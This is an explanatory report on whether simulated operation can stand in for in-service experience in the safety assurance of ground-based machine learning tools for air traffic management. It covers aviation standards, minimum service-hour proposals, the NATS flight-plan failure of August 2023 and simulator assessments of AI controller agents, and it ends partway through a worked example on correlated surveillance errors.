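# Simulated operation as a substitute for in-service experience in the assurance of ground-based machine learning systems

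## Ground-based machine learning, safety assurance and service experience

Ground-based aviation systems are the equipment and software on the ground that support air traffic management and air navigation services. They include controllers' traffic displays, the processors that hold flight plans, and a growing number of tools that make predictions or recommendations. Before a service provider relies on such a system, it has to show that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in that claim.

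In-service experience, the recorded behaviour of a product in real operational use, can supply part of the assurance evidence, but a new product has no such record. This matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software, because some of the other evidence that aviation relies on is hard to produce for a system that learned its behaviour from data. In simulated operation, developers run the system as if it were in service while a computer generates or replays some or all of its surroundings. They can build up hours in this way long before any controller depends on the system. How far those hours can substitute for a service record is an open question in aviation, and depends partly on what credit a real service record is given.

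### Two ground-based tools

The first of two recurring examples is a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, which are predicted breaches of the fixed minimum distances they must keep between aircraft. The tool uses positions, speeds and flight plans to estimate where each aircraft will be over the next several minutes, and alerts the controller when two paths come too close. A conventional version extrapolates each path from equations of motion and tables of aircraft performance, while a machine learning version has learned from recorded flights how aircraft climb, descend and turn in practice. Either version can miss a real conflict or give a false warning, and controllers soon stop paying attention to a tool that gives too many false warnings.

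The other example is a system that plans traffic flow hours ahead instead of minutes. It compares the number of flights due in each block of airspace with the number its controllers can handle, then proposes delays on the ground or different routes. A bad plan is more likely to overload a team of controllers than to bring two aircraft together directly, which will seldom happen. Overloaded controllers have less margin for anything else that goes wrong.

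Both tools advise people, whose response changes the traffic that follows. When a controller responds to a warning by turning one of the aircraft, no conflict happens, and it is then hard to tell whether the warning was correct. This is as much a problem in real service as in a simulator.

### What machine learning changes

In conventional development, an engineer writes requirements for a function, refines them into more detailed ones, and writes code to meet each. An auditor can then trace any requirement to the lines that implement it, and any line back to the requirement it serves. Auditors can't trace a machine learning model this way, because training adjusts a large set of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the data, and no particular parameter corresponds to an instruction such as "warn when two climbing aircraft will pass within five miles". SAE International and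 EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from the committee drafting aviation's machine learning standard, describes the same contrast. It says that in traditional engineering people design software for other people to read, whereas the complex design of a machine learning model is not directly understandable by humans, and nobody can trace its low-level design directly to functional needs.

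Only the data and the measured performance remain traceable. The committee therefore describes its approach as performance-based because, in its view, safety in machine learning amounts to performance at thresholds together with a decision about how much error to accept. Assurance then depends more on testing, and so on where the test conditions came from.

### Assurance levels and the standards in play

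An assurance level sets how rigorous a developer must be, according to how serious a failure would be. Airborne items have design assurance levels (DAL), from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Ground software has two scales, AL and SWAL, and 1 is the strictest level on both. The level is based on a safety assessment of the whole system, so the same model may need different levels in different settings. A conflict tool that backs up an attentive controller and an independent alarm carries less of the risk than one the controller has come to depend on. After approval, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects air traffic service providers to use the experience they gain in use to confirm that the levels were appropriate.

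An assurance level describes a process and does not give a failure rate. RTCA, the US body that writes many of these standards, said this explicitly in DO-178B, its 1992 standard for airborne software. Its committee had looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, and concluded that no available method deserved enough confidence. Engineers in the rest of aviation safety do reason in failures per hour, and this difference is a recurring problem for proposals to give credit for service experience.

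The central standard for ground software is *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2012), published in Europe by EUROCAE as ED-109A and in the United States by its counterpart RTCA as DO-278A. Europe also uses EUROCAE's ED-153, *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009), which defines the SWAL scale. ANS stands for air navigation services.

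Neither standard covers training data or learned parameters. ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is meant to fill that gap. It applies to airborne and ground systems and introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers assure as a single entity. Existing standards continue to govern everything outside the constituent.

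Draft 7, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, had a deliberately narrow scope. It covered only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and that stop learning before deployment. Developers could not use it at all if the safety assessment called for a level stricter than DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. It also excluded information security and human factors. A conflict tool trained on recorded flights and then frozen could fall within these limits. The draft did not cover reinforcement learning, such as a flow tool learning by trial and error in a simulator, which the committee planned to address in a later issue.

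The timetable has slipped. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the worked use cases and the report on reinforcement learning are all targeted for mid-2027, so developers may have the standard without its examples for at least some months.

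EASA has been preparing its own rules in parallel. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual fields of aviation regulation. A notice of this kind opens a consultation, and its proposals are not binding until the agency adopts a final text.

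### How conventional software earns credit for service

Under DO-178B, a developer could offer "product service history" as an alternative way to meet some of the standard's objectives. RTCA defined this as a contiguous period during which the software operates in a known environment and its users record successive failures. Developers usually relied on it when they lacked the requirements documents and test records that an authority would expect. This was often the case for software bought off the shelf or written years earlier to another standard, but such software might have run for a long time in many installations.

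Such a history covers only part of what assurance requires. DO-178B set 66 objectives for software at the strictest level. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the FAA, explains that about 60 per cent of these concern verification, and that long use verifies code to some degree by executing it. A service record also contains some evidence of configuration management and problem reporting, but none of planning, development or quality assurance. Several committees tried to draw up tables of the objectives a developer could trade against service history, but no table won general acceptance.

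Ferrell and Ferrell broke the definition into four groups of questions that an evaluator should ask about any service record. In a companion volume, *Software Service History Report* (2002), they studied only airborne software but expected many of the same issues to arise in ground-based software. Their questions are still the clearest account of what makes service experience count as evidence, and they apply to simulated hours with little change.

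Problem reporting is possibly the most often neglected of the four. A thousand hours without a reported failure are weak evidence if nobody could have reported one. Ferrell and Ferrell listed the ways reports go missing: users find a workaround and stop mentioning the fault, suppliers ask for no further reports of a fault they already know about, and some suppliers don't count problems they find themselves. The hours also stop forming a single record if some sites install a patch and others do not, and only hours from versions clearly similar to the intended one should count. For the conflict tool, the evaluator would want to know whether controllers log the warnings they dismiss, and who decides whether a dismissed warning was an error.

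Operation concerns how people used the software: in which modes, for which functions, and with what training and procedures. The handbook's example is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused software with a good record on Ariane 4, including an alignment function that ran for 50 seconds to suit a launch sequence no longer in use. On the new rocket that function raised a software exception, the backup and primary processors failed in turn, and the launcher destroyed itself. Ferrell and Ferrell concluded from cases like this that if 10,000 copies of a product are in use but only ten are in operations similar to the proposed one, only the experience of those ten counts toward the claim. They also warned against records that contain only normal operation, since backup modes and fault handling may never have run.

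The handbook uses "environment" to mean mainly the computing environment: hardware, memory, timing, interfaces and data. For example, the designers of the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran expected it to run for hours at a time. During the Gulf War its operators kept it switched on for days, and an uncorrected drift in its clock grew until the system no longer worked properly and failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991. Ground systems are further complicated by adaptation data, which fit a general product to one site by specifying the local airways, sectors and radar positions. A conflict tool that has worked well for five years at one control centre will use different adaptation data at the next, and if it is a machine learning tool, its model will have been trained on the first centre's traffic.

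Ferrell and Ferrell argued that service experience should strictly be judged by whether the software has exercised all of its functions repeatedly and correctly, not by time. Hours serve as a proxy because more functions come into play as time passes. The proxy fails if the applicant counts every hour of flight for a function that runs only during landing. Take-offs, landings or operator queries may then be better units. The flow tool presents the same problem, since it may run all year, but the decisions that test it come on days of storms or strikes. DO-178B also left open when a change to the software should reset the count of service time. This question could cause the most difficulty for machine learning, since retraining a model can alter its behaviour everywhere, and a developer who retrains every few months might never complete a year's record on a single version.

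In practice, authorities have granted this credit sparingly. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) turned the existing guidance into decision diagrams in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a Thales Avionics study for the FAA, and found that most paths ended with the applicant discarding the data. They found credit under consideration in certification projects only for electronic hardware at level D, the lowest level with any safety requirement, and none for software. Simulated operation would therefore replace a form of evidence that is well established in guidance but has been little used for software, at least in the airborne projects these researchers knew.

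### Proposals for a minimum period

The handbook did not specify the time required. An RTCA subgroup on ground systems had discussed minimum durations that would increase with criticality, but its members did not reach consensus. The proposals came from software reliability modelling, which some members did not consider a mature field.

Mutuel and colleagues did propose numbers, by treating the system as a black box and working down from its safety target. They start from a failure condition, meaning the effect on the aircraft, and from the probability per flight hour that aviation rules allow for it, P_S. The reused component accounts for only a share of that condition, C_R. The component's own probability of failure, P_R, must then satisfy

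P_R < P_S / C_R

and the applicant can support this by showing no more than one failure in C_R / P_S hours of service. The table gives the resulting minimums beside the limits in EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Upper limit per flight hour | Minimum service proposed by Mutuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | more than 1,000,000 equivalent flight hours |
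| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | more than 10,000 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | more than 100 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | more than 1 |
| E | None | none | none |

The periods look short compared with the limits because, at every level, they correspond to one in a thousand component failures causing the failure condition. If every component failure caused it, the level A period would be a billion hours.

In addition to the hours, the applicant must establish an "equivalent design assurance level" from how the product has behaved. At level A, the product has performed only its intended function, without any fault. At level C, it may also have other functions and a limited number of known minor faults. The higher levels also require a fuller description of the system, with independent confirmation. Together with an estimate of the severity of the failures to which the product could contribute, the equivalent level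 supports a claim of equivalent safety.

Mutuel and colleagues acknowledge most of the derivation's weak points. Lacking better statistics, they assume that design faults occur as often as random hardware faults. They concede that C_R may be difficult to justify, and that an applicant who produces a value has no guarantee of acceptance. The report is not FAA policy, and industry had not yet applied the method in 2016. Its numbers also come from large transport aircraft. Flight hours are hard to apply to ground systems, where a conflict tool may monitor a hundred aircraft at once, so one hour of operation could count as one hour or as a hundred. Few learned models would suit the method, because Mutuel and colleagues accept only descriptions that make a system's behaviour predictable in use and advise applicants to reduce complexity.

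Other bodies have arrived at very different figures. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, published *Recommendations for ANS Software* in 2005. The document, which ED-153 replaced in 2009, called for at least a year (8,760 hours) of service without failure at SWAL 2 and six months (4,380 hours) at SWAL 3. It allowed no such credit at SWAL 1. EUROCONTROL based the figures on engineering judgement and experience of operating such systems, and ruled out reliability models as a justification. Mutuel and colleagues report that EASA regarded more than 100,000 hours as sufficient for off-the-shelf electronic hardware at level C.

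Draft 7 of ED-324 stops at DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2, so the service experience figures for these levels are the most relevant to a machine learning tool. They are 100 hours, 8,760 hours and 100,000 hours respectively. The figures use different units and apply to different kinds of product, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the thousandfold range suggests that aviation has no settled view of how much service experience a given level should require.

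### Kinds of simulated operation

Several practices go under the name of simulation, and they leave out different parts of reality.

In a replay, engineers feed recorded operational data to the system, and its outputs cannot change what follows. The recorded aircraft keep to their recorded paths whether or not the conflict tool issues a warning. In closed-loop simulation, aircraft, controllers or other systems respond to the system under test. If a simulated controller acts on a warning, a simulated crew turns, and the tool must then handle the resulting traffic. Using human controllers can also show whether people understand the tool and trust it appropriately, but the simulation can then run no faster than real time.

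Shadow operation means running the system on live operational data while withholding its outputs from those who control traffic, so that it has no influence on operations. The traffic, the weather and the faults in the incoming data are all real. Despite its name, EUROCONTROL's *SHADOW* is a real-time simulator for traffic flow management. It supports exercises with people in the loop and can run in closed loop with air traffic control simulators. A flow tool tested on it would be in simulation, not in shadow operation as defined here.

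Simulators also produce training data. Recorded traffic contains very few near-collisions, so a developer may generate artificial ones to give a conflict tool enough examples to learn from. Simulated operation offered as safety evidence is a separate use that comes later, when the model is frozen, to test how the finished product behaves. The two uses are easiest to confuse when a system learned by trial and error inside a simulator. A long and successful run in that same simulator shows that training worked, but does not show how the system would handle traffic that the simulator never produced.

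### The wording on simulated hours

ED-109A/DO-278A and ED-153 are available only for purchase, so the public evidence on how they treat simulated hours is indirect. It consists mainly of EUROCONTROL's 2005 text and the comparison of standards that Mutuel and colleagues attached to their report.

EUROCONTROL's wording is more direct. It bases credit on the sufficiency and relevance of the experience. Its possible sources of sufficient data include "long duration of simulation of new ANS systems", running a new system in parallel with the operational one, and multiple shadow operations at many locations. For the experience to be relevant, the software must have run in all the operational modes that matter and with the relevant combinations of input. If the earlier operating environment differs from the intended one, the developer must do additional verification. If a failure contradicts the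 safety assessment, related experience from before its correction no longer counts. Hours from several copies may be added together, provided that each copy's environment is relevant and that a single copy accounts for an agreed percentage of the total. This percentage would limit the credit available from running many simulators in parallel for a short time.

The passage deals mainly with off-the-shelf software, a category EUROCONTROL extended to anything developed earlier without regard to the standard. It offers service experience as a way to meet verification objectives that lack other evidence. The status of the minimum hours that follow was disputed from the start. The original ED-109 gave them in a note, for information only, after a compromise with airworthiness experts, but EUROCONTROL's software task force made them normative in its own document.

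DO-278A, as reproduced by Mutuel and colleagues, defines service experience as intervals of time in which the software operates in a "known relevant and controlled environment" while someone records successive failures. Unlike the airborne standard DO-178C, it does not require a contiguous period. It defines an in-service hour as an hour's use of the software "in a controlled environment functionally equivalent to the target environment". On its face, that phrase covers a sufficiently good simulator as well as a control centre. Whether a given simulator qualifies depends on what makes an environment functionally equivalent, which the definition does not specify.

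The comparison also covers DO-248C, RTCA's volume of supporting information. One of its discussion papers lists single or multiple shadow-mode operation and long-duration simulation among the conditions of test or evaluation that can yield experience for ground software. According to the paper, "test" should not be taken in its ordinary sense, because such experience requires operational information, such as workload. A bench test that feeds the conflict tool one prepared encounter after another would seem to fall short of this requirement, and a simulated working day with realistic traffic would seem to come closer. These texts date from 2011 or earlier and were written with conventional software in mind, so they do not show what an approval authority would accept for a machine learning tool.

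Mutuel and colleagues considered the same problem for airborne systems and were less comfortable describing simulated operation as service. They wrote that a product without usable field data may need a "new service history" created from in-house simulators and test benches. They suggested calling such a record something else, such as endurance testing or robustness testing, but would still have accepted it as an alternative method for certification credit.

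Newer documents may settle some of this. A EUROCAE subgroup has been drafting ED-337, which is meant to add off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history to the airborne and ground standards. Its publication target was June 2026. ED-324 matters most for the two tools described here. The August 2025 slides on its Draft 7 contain nothing about service experience or simulated operation, so how the standard will treat them is unknown until it is published.

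## The case for counting simulated operation as experience

Although the standards leave the question open, the argument for treating simulated hours as service hours is simple to state:

1. Credit for service rewards exposure. A product earns it by meeting the conditions of its intended use and behaving correctly in them.
2. A simulator can reproduce those conditions.
3. A simulator also records every failure, because its operators know the true state of the simulated traffic and can compare each output with it.
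4. Simulated exposure therefore deserves the same credit as real exposure.

Existing guidance supports the claim about exposure reasonably well. DO-178B's definition of service history does not require that anyone relied on the output. Mutuel and colleagues add that the data must come from an environment "at least shown to have been similar" to the target.

Software reliability engineers already work on much the same principle. They estimate the operational profile, which is how often different inputs occur in real use, and draw test inputs at those frequencies to estimate how often the software is likely to fail. Such a test is in effect a sample of future service, whether the inputs come from a live feed or a generator. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe such testing as established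 practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards. They considered it still in its infancy for machine learning, and knew of only two recent works that explicitly used the operational profile in testing.

We can also infer less from exposure, real or simulated, when a system uses machine learning. A learned model can be right about one input and wrong about another that is almost identical, so Dong and colleagues combine the operational profile with tests of the region around each input. A simulator can supply those tests because it can repeat the same traffic with one aircraft flying a knot faster, which real service can't do.

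The claim that a simulator reproduces operating conditions is harder to defend, and developers often have good reasons to make the conditions differ. Ferrell and Ferrell observed that experience in a dissimilar environment may cover more of the possible inputs and so uncover more hidden errors, but that evaluators may not use it to calculate error rates. A simulator set to produce constant storms and near-collisions is good for finding faults, but its hours provide little evidence about the failure rate in ordinary traffic unless someone corrects for the unusual mix of conditions.

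The clearest advantage of simulation is that engineers can check the system's outputs against the truth. When a simulated controller turns an aircraft after a warning, engineers can run the same traffic again without the turn and find out whether the warning was correct. Simulation also avoids the gaps in problem reporting that weaken many service records. However, automatic checks catch only failures that someone has defined in advance, and defining them is difficult in air traffic control.

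### Who wants simulation to count, and as what

Advocates in industry usually ask for something weaker than equivalence. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a panel about machine learning at a US business aviation convention. Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, argued there that certification cannot keep pace with technology while it depends on purely physical validation. Damush called for "computational assurance: simulation, digital twins, model-based certification". A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, built from that system's data. Damush was speaking about aircraft, and wanted authorities to accept simulation as certification evidence. In the reported remarks, Damush did not propose counting simulated hours as hours in service.

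Researchers on Project Bluebird take a similar position on ground systems. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which controls en route traffic over the UK. Its main product is a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) present the twin as a place to train and evaluate AI agents, by which they mean any AI-based decision support in tactical air traffic control. They consider automated testing insufficient on its own and want qualified controllers to judge the agents as well.

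EUROCONTROL's 2005 recommendations and the study by Mutuel and colleagues come closer to counting simulation as in-service experience. But neither gave a rate for converting simulated hours into real ones, so the argument for full equivalence goes further than most of its likely supporters have.

### Why ground systems suit the argument

Simulation is easier for ground-based systems than for airborne ones. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who spoke on the same panel as Damush, said that developers must prove their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry an aircraft will meet. A simulator for an airborne camera would have to render all of these convincingly. A conflict tool receives only digital messages containing positions, speeds, flight plans and controllers' instructions. Engineers can record those messages and feed them into the same software on the same hardware.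 If the timing is also the same, the software cannot distinguish the replay from the original.

The London twin shows how much material of this kind a provider may hold. NATS has data on more than 20 million flights since 2016, including aircraft positions about every six seconds, and a live feed adds current traffic. A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded or live tracks, so the traffic entering a simulated sector is real. Once an aircraft enters, a probabilistic model determines its movement and an agent can give it instructions.

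Ground systems also stay in one place. The twin represents the centre's 32 basic sectors and uses the airspace definitions in force on the date of the traffic. A developer could likewise load a simulator with the adaptation data of the centre that intends to buy the tool. Simulated hours for that centre could be more relevant than real hours from a different one under Ferrell and Ferrell's test of similar operations. This is probably the best argument for equivalence.

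The twin can also run at up to 200 times real time. At that rate, the 8,760 hours that EUROCONTROL once required at SWAL 2 would take less than two days, and 100,000 hours would take about three weeks. The software under test would have to run that fast too, and human controllers could not take part. Accelerated runs could also miss faults that depend on how long a machine has been switched on, such as the clock drift in the Patriot battery.

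### The problem of first deployment

If authorities required service experience before approval, no new system could qualify, because a system gains that experience only after a provider deploys it. Developers of conventional software avoid this problem because they can rely on complete requirements, reviews and tests instead. Developers of machine learning systems have less of this evidence, so the problem is more serious for them.

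*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an undated case study based on Project Bluebird, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical trial in one London sector. An agent that learned by trial and error in the twin recommends instructions, and a controller accepts, changes or rejects each one. According to the case study, the UK has no established regulatory pathway for such a tool in live airspace, and no precedent for deciding when a trial should begin or stop. The case study proposes that the agent first pass an assessment in the twin. The supervised trial would then produce the operational evidence that regulators need before going further.

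The circularity argument is sound, but it shows only that some evidence other than service has to come first, not that simulated hours are worth as much as real ones. Simulation is also not the only way to begin, since shadow operation and closely supervised trials both produce real experience before anyone depends on the system.

### Rare events and the UK failure of August 2023

A simulator can also produce rare situations on demand. Real service consists mostly of ordinary traffic, and the situations that matter most for safety may not occur for years. Pepper and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must cover improbable but plausible climb rates, speeds and response delays, and their simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. Their simulator does not yet cover all such situations, because they leave radio failures and intrusions into controlled airspace to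 future work.

A failure in the UK shows how little a long service record may reveal about rare inputs. NATS uses FPRSA-R, a conventional software subsystem, to convert flight plans from a European message format into one that the UK's older flight data system can read. NATS reported in its *Major Incident Investigation Final Report* (2024) that the subsystem had processed over 15 million flight plans since entering service on 19 September 2018. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned a separate inquiry by an independent panel. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) repeats the figure but attributes it to NATS, so it does not independently confirm it. The figure is plausible, though, because it averages about 8,300 plans a day up to the failure, and the subsystem typically handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy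 times.

On 28 August 2023 the subsystem received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It had to identify where the route entered and left UK airspace. After finding the entry point, it looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL's system had added them later. The next was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

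Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at a rate of about 60 an hour. Neither inquiry found that the failure had caused a safety incident. But it disrupted the journeys of over 700,000 people, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

By then the software had been in service for about 43,000 hours, almost five times EUROCONTROL's old minimum for SWAL 2. NATS found that the failure required six conditions to occur at once, which had not happened in nearly five years of traffic. To this extent the case supports the rare-event argument.

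This failure does not show that simulation would have done better. Before deployment, testers ran large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans through the system and missed the fault. Replaying every plan from the system's years in service would also have missed it, because no plan had yet contained the combination that triggered it. Artificial plans would probably have exposed the fault only if their designers had deliberately varied where duplicate waypoint names fell along a route.

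They would have had reason to try this. The panel cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share abbreviations, and NATS's design document described how to handle duplicates, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that rule when it wrote the code. NATS maintains that the particular combination was extremely difficult to predict. The panel nevertheless expected the supplier's tests and NATS's acceptance checks to cover the specified rule, and recommended that NATS review its software assurance process. One test written for that rule would probably have been more useful than several million more plans, real or simulated.

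The lesson applies less directly to machine learning. An auditor could have looked for the missing rule in this code, and the fault was noticeable because it stopped the system. In an unfamiliar situation, a learned flow tool might instead return a poor plan that looks like any other. The failure would then appear in a service record or simulator log only if someone had checked the plan.

### How controllers qualify

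Authorities already rely on simulators to judge air traffic controllers, even though auditors can't trace a controller's reasoning line by line any more than they can a machine learning system's. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course that NATS gives new trainees, which lasts five months and includes about 30 exercises on a high-fidelity simulator. The trainees control a fictional sector called Medway by voice, while another person plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. UK regulations set the training objectives, and NATS maps each one to a method of teaching and assessment.

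After further training, successful candidates move to an operational centre, where they handle live traffic beside an instructor who can take over. An assessor eventually decides whether they may work alone. This precedent appeals to supporters of equivalence because people who perform well in simulation are allowed to work with real aircraft.

### Machine Basic Training

Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course into Machine Basic Training, a version for AI agents. They held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the college's 39 practical objectives a machine could reasonably attempt. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and left out communication and human factors because the agents send instructions through a software interface. They also rebuilt the college's exercises in the Bluebird twin, ran trainees' logged instructions through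 them, and checked that the simulated aircraft behaved enough like the college's to preserve the intended conflicts.

Agents can practise on about 30 exercises but do not see the assessment exercises in advance. In the assessment, an agent controls three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. Small isolated errors seldom fail an agent, but repeated flaws in technique may.

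The researchers also tested whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The mean rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree about a borderline performance. They were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring people.

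Two agents took the assessment in January 2025, neither of them a machine learning model. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with an evolutionary optimisation algorithm. A revised Hawk took the assessment again in August.

| Agent and date | Competencies graded satisfactory | Competencies graded unsatisfactory |
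|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Hawk's developers had used the January reports to improve it, and the August test appears to have used the same three exercises, so part of the gain may be specific to those exercises. The case study of the hypothetical trial states that its reinforcement learning agent has completed this assessment, but Carvell and colleagues report results only for Hawk and Falcon.

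The safety grades are the most informative result. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the required minimum, but the assessor still failed it because in several situations it had not *ensured* separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds. An assessor of Hawk also recorded no loss of separation, but noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A simulator that logged only breaches of the minimum distance would have recorded no failures in these runs. This is a problem for the claim that a simulator records every failure, although expert observers can reduce the problem.

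The assessment is also very short, with each agent controlling traffic for ninety minutes in total. The evidence came from carefully designed exercises and the judgement of people who know what good controlling looks like, and almost none of it came from accumulated time. The training precedent is therefore good support for using simulators to examine a system, but much weaker support for counting the hours a system spends in one as experience.

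### The supervised live stage

The training precedent is also open to an objection. Trainees do not go straight from the simulator to working alone, as they could if simulation were a full substitute for experience.

Supporters of equivalence could reply that the live stage partly makes up for the limits of the college's simulator. Medway is fictional, so trainees still have to learn the routes, traffic and local agreements of a real sector. An agent tested in a twin of the actual centre would already have encountered many of these. Supporters could also reply that a decision-support tool is always supervised, since a controller issues every instruction to pilots. Simulation would then only have to qualify the tool to work under supervision, as it already does for human trainees.

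A twin of the right sector can cover only the differences its builders know about. According to the trial case study, the agent learned from clean and complete data, whereas live radar and flight plan feeds may be noisy, late or missing, possibly without any obvious sign to the agent or the controller. Replay can reproduce past data faults if the recording preserved them, but not a kind of fault that has yet to happen.

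The argument from permanent supervision depends on how closely the controller watches the tool. A controller who has used a reliable tool for months expects it to be right, unlike an instructor sitting beside a trainee, who expects mistakes. The case study refers to decades of research in which people who supervised effective automation became passive monitors and lost track of the situation. For this reason, the proposed trial would record every recommendation and response and add a dedicated safety officer, whom an ordinary control room would not have.

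The objection therefore holds against fully substituting simulated operation for in-service experience. The way controllers qualify is a good reason to let a tool that has passed a demanding simulator assessment advise on live traffic under close supervision. But authorities do not relax supervision because of simulated hours alone, even for trainees with excellent simulator grades, so the way controllers qualify gives no reason to do so for a tool.

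## The case for counting only real service

Controllers who do well in a simulator must still handle live traffic under supervision. On a stricter view than equivalence, ground-based systems should be treated the same way. On this view, simulation is valuable testing, but it is a different kind of evidence from in-service experience, so no number of simulated hours can replace an hour of service. A failure in a simulator is a good reason to fix the product, but a long run without failure is mainly evidence of how the product handles the simulator's own traffic, and doesn't establish how it would behave at a control centre.

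The view rests on four premises:

1. Nobody chooses the conditions of real service, whereas a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include.
2. A simulator and the system it tests can share a mistaken assumption, so that they agree and are both wrong.
3. Real use brings degraded sensors, maintenance, interface faults and controllers who are responsible for the outcome.
4. Simulated hours are cheap and can repeat one another, so a large total may contain little independent evidence.

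Natasha Neogi of NASA's Langley Research Center came close to this view in a talk to the FAA, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (2024). She called simulation a needed check on machine learning components but insufficient as evidence, because of inaccurate models and wrong assumptions about the environment, the operator's response and the computer that runs the software. But she did not offer service hours as the remedy, and she considered testing alone insufficient too.

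### Conditions that nobody chose

Real service exposes a system to traffic, weather and faults whether or not the developer expected them, so a service record contains some evidence about conditions that nobody listed. Service eventually exposed NATS's system to a flight plan that its testers had not simulated, although the evidence came only when that plan stopped the system in August 2023.

Adding variation to simulated training data does not always prepare a model for real conditions. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a model to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from computer-generated images, then tested it on real photographs of a mock-up. To prepare the model for harsh sunlight, Dolgov varied the brightness and contrast of the training images and added glare, blur and noise. In the more accurate version of the model, these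 changes reduced the average rotation error under soft light from 1.17 to 0.99 radians. Under a lamp that imitated direct sunlight, they changed the error by no more than it varied between repeat runs.

Air traffic simulations have similar gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) compares simulated flight times with surveillance records of real flights. About 70 per cent of the simulations predicted the real aircraft's performance, and the study attributes misses to tactical deviations from the filed flight plan. A simulator whose aircraft always fly as filed would omit these deviations, which a conflict detection tool must handle every day.

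Developers can replay recorded traffic instead of simulating it. A year of recordings includes events they would never have thought to simulate, but a replay can still contain engineers' assumptions. *Stone Soup* (2025), a study of aircraft tracking, takes recorded positions of aircraft over Great Britain as the truth and then simulates what two radars, at Manchester and Heathrow, would have detected. Engineers choose the sensor errors in such a test, even though the traffic is real.

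Real conditions also change. TCAS, the collision avoidance system carried by airliners, came into wide use in the mid-1990s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that its design depends on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that were appropriate then but no longer hold. As traffic grew denser, TCAS became prone to nuisance alerts, especially around busy airports. Service revealed the problem, which is consistent with the strict view, but a service record from the 1990s would probably not have predicted it.

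This premise is therefore a strong objection to traffic that developers generate, but a much weaker one to a long, recent replay with its original sensor data. It is barely an objection to shadow operation, where developers don't choose the conditions any more than they do in service.

### A shared mistake, worked through

A conflict detection tool never receives an aircraft's exact position. Errors in position and velocity make conflict detection probabilistic, as *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) explains for drone traffic. The developer needs a model of these errors and may use the same model to train and test the tool.

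Suppose that each surveillance report gives an estimate of how far apart two aircraft will pass, with a standard error of 400 metres. The developer assumes that the errors in successive reports are independent. The average of 16 reports then has a standard error of

400 / √16 = 100 metres.

The developer generates training data on this assumption, and the model learns to rely on the average. It gives no warning if the average exceeds the minimum distance by more than 300 metres, which is three standard errors. When two aircraft are going to pass at exactly the minimum distance, the tool will give no warning in about one case in 740.

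If the errors actually persist, so that all 16 reports on a pair of aircraft are wrong by the same amount, averaging does not reduce them. The standard error remains 400 metres, and the 300-metre margin is three quarters of it. The tool then fails to warn in about 23 per cent of the same cases.

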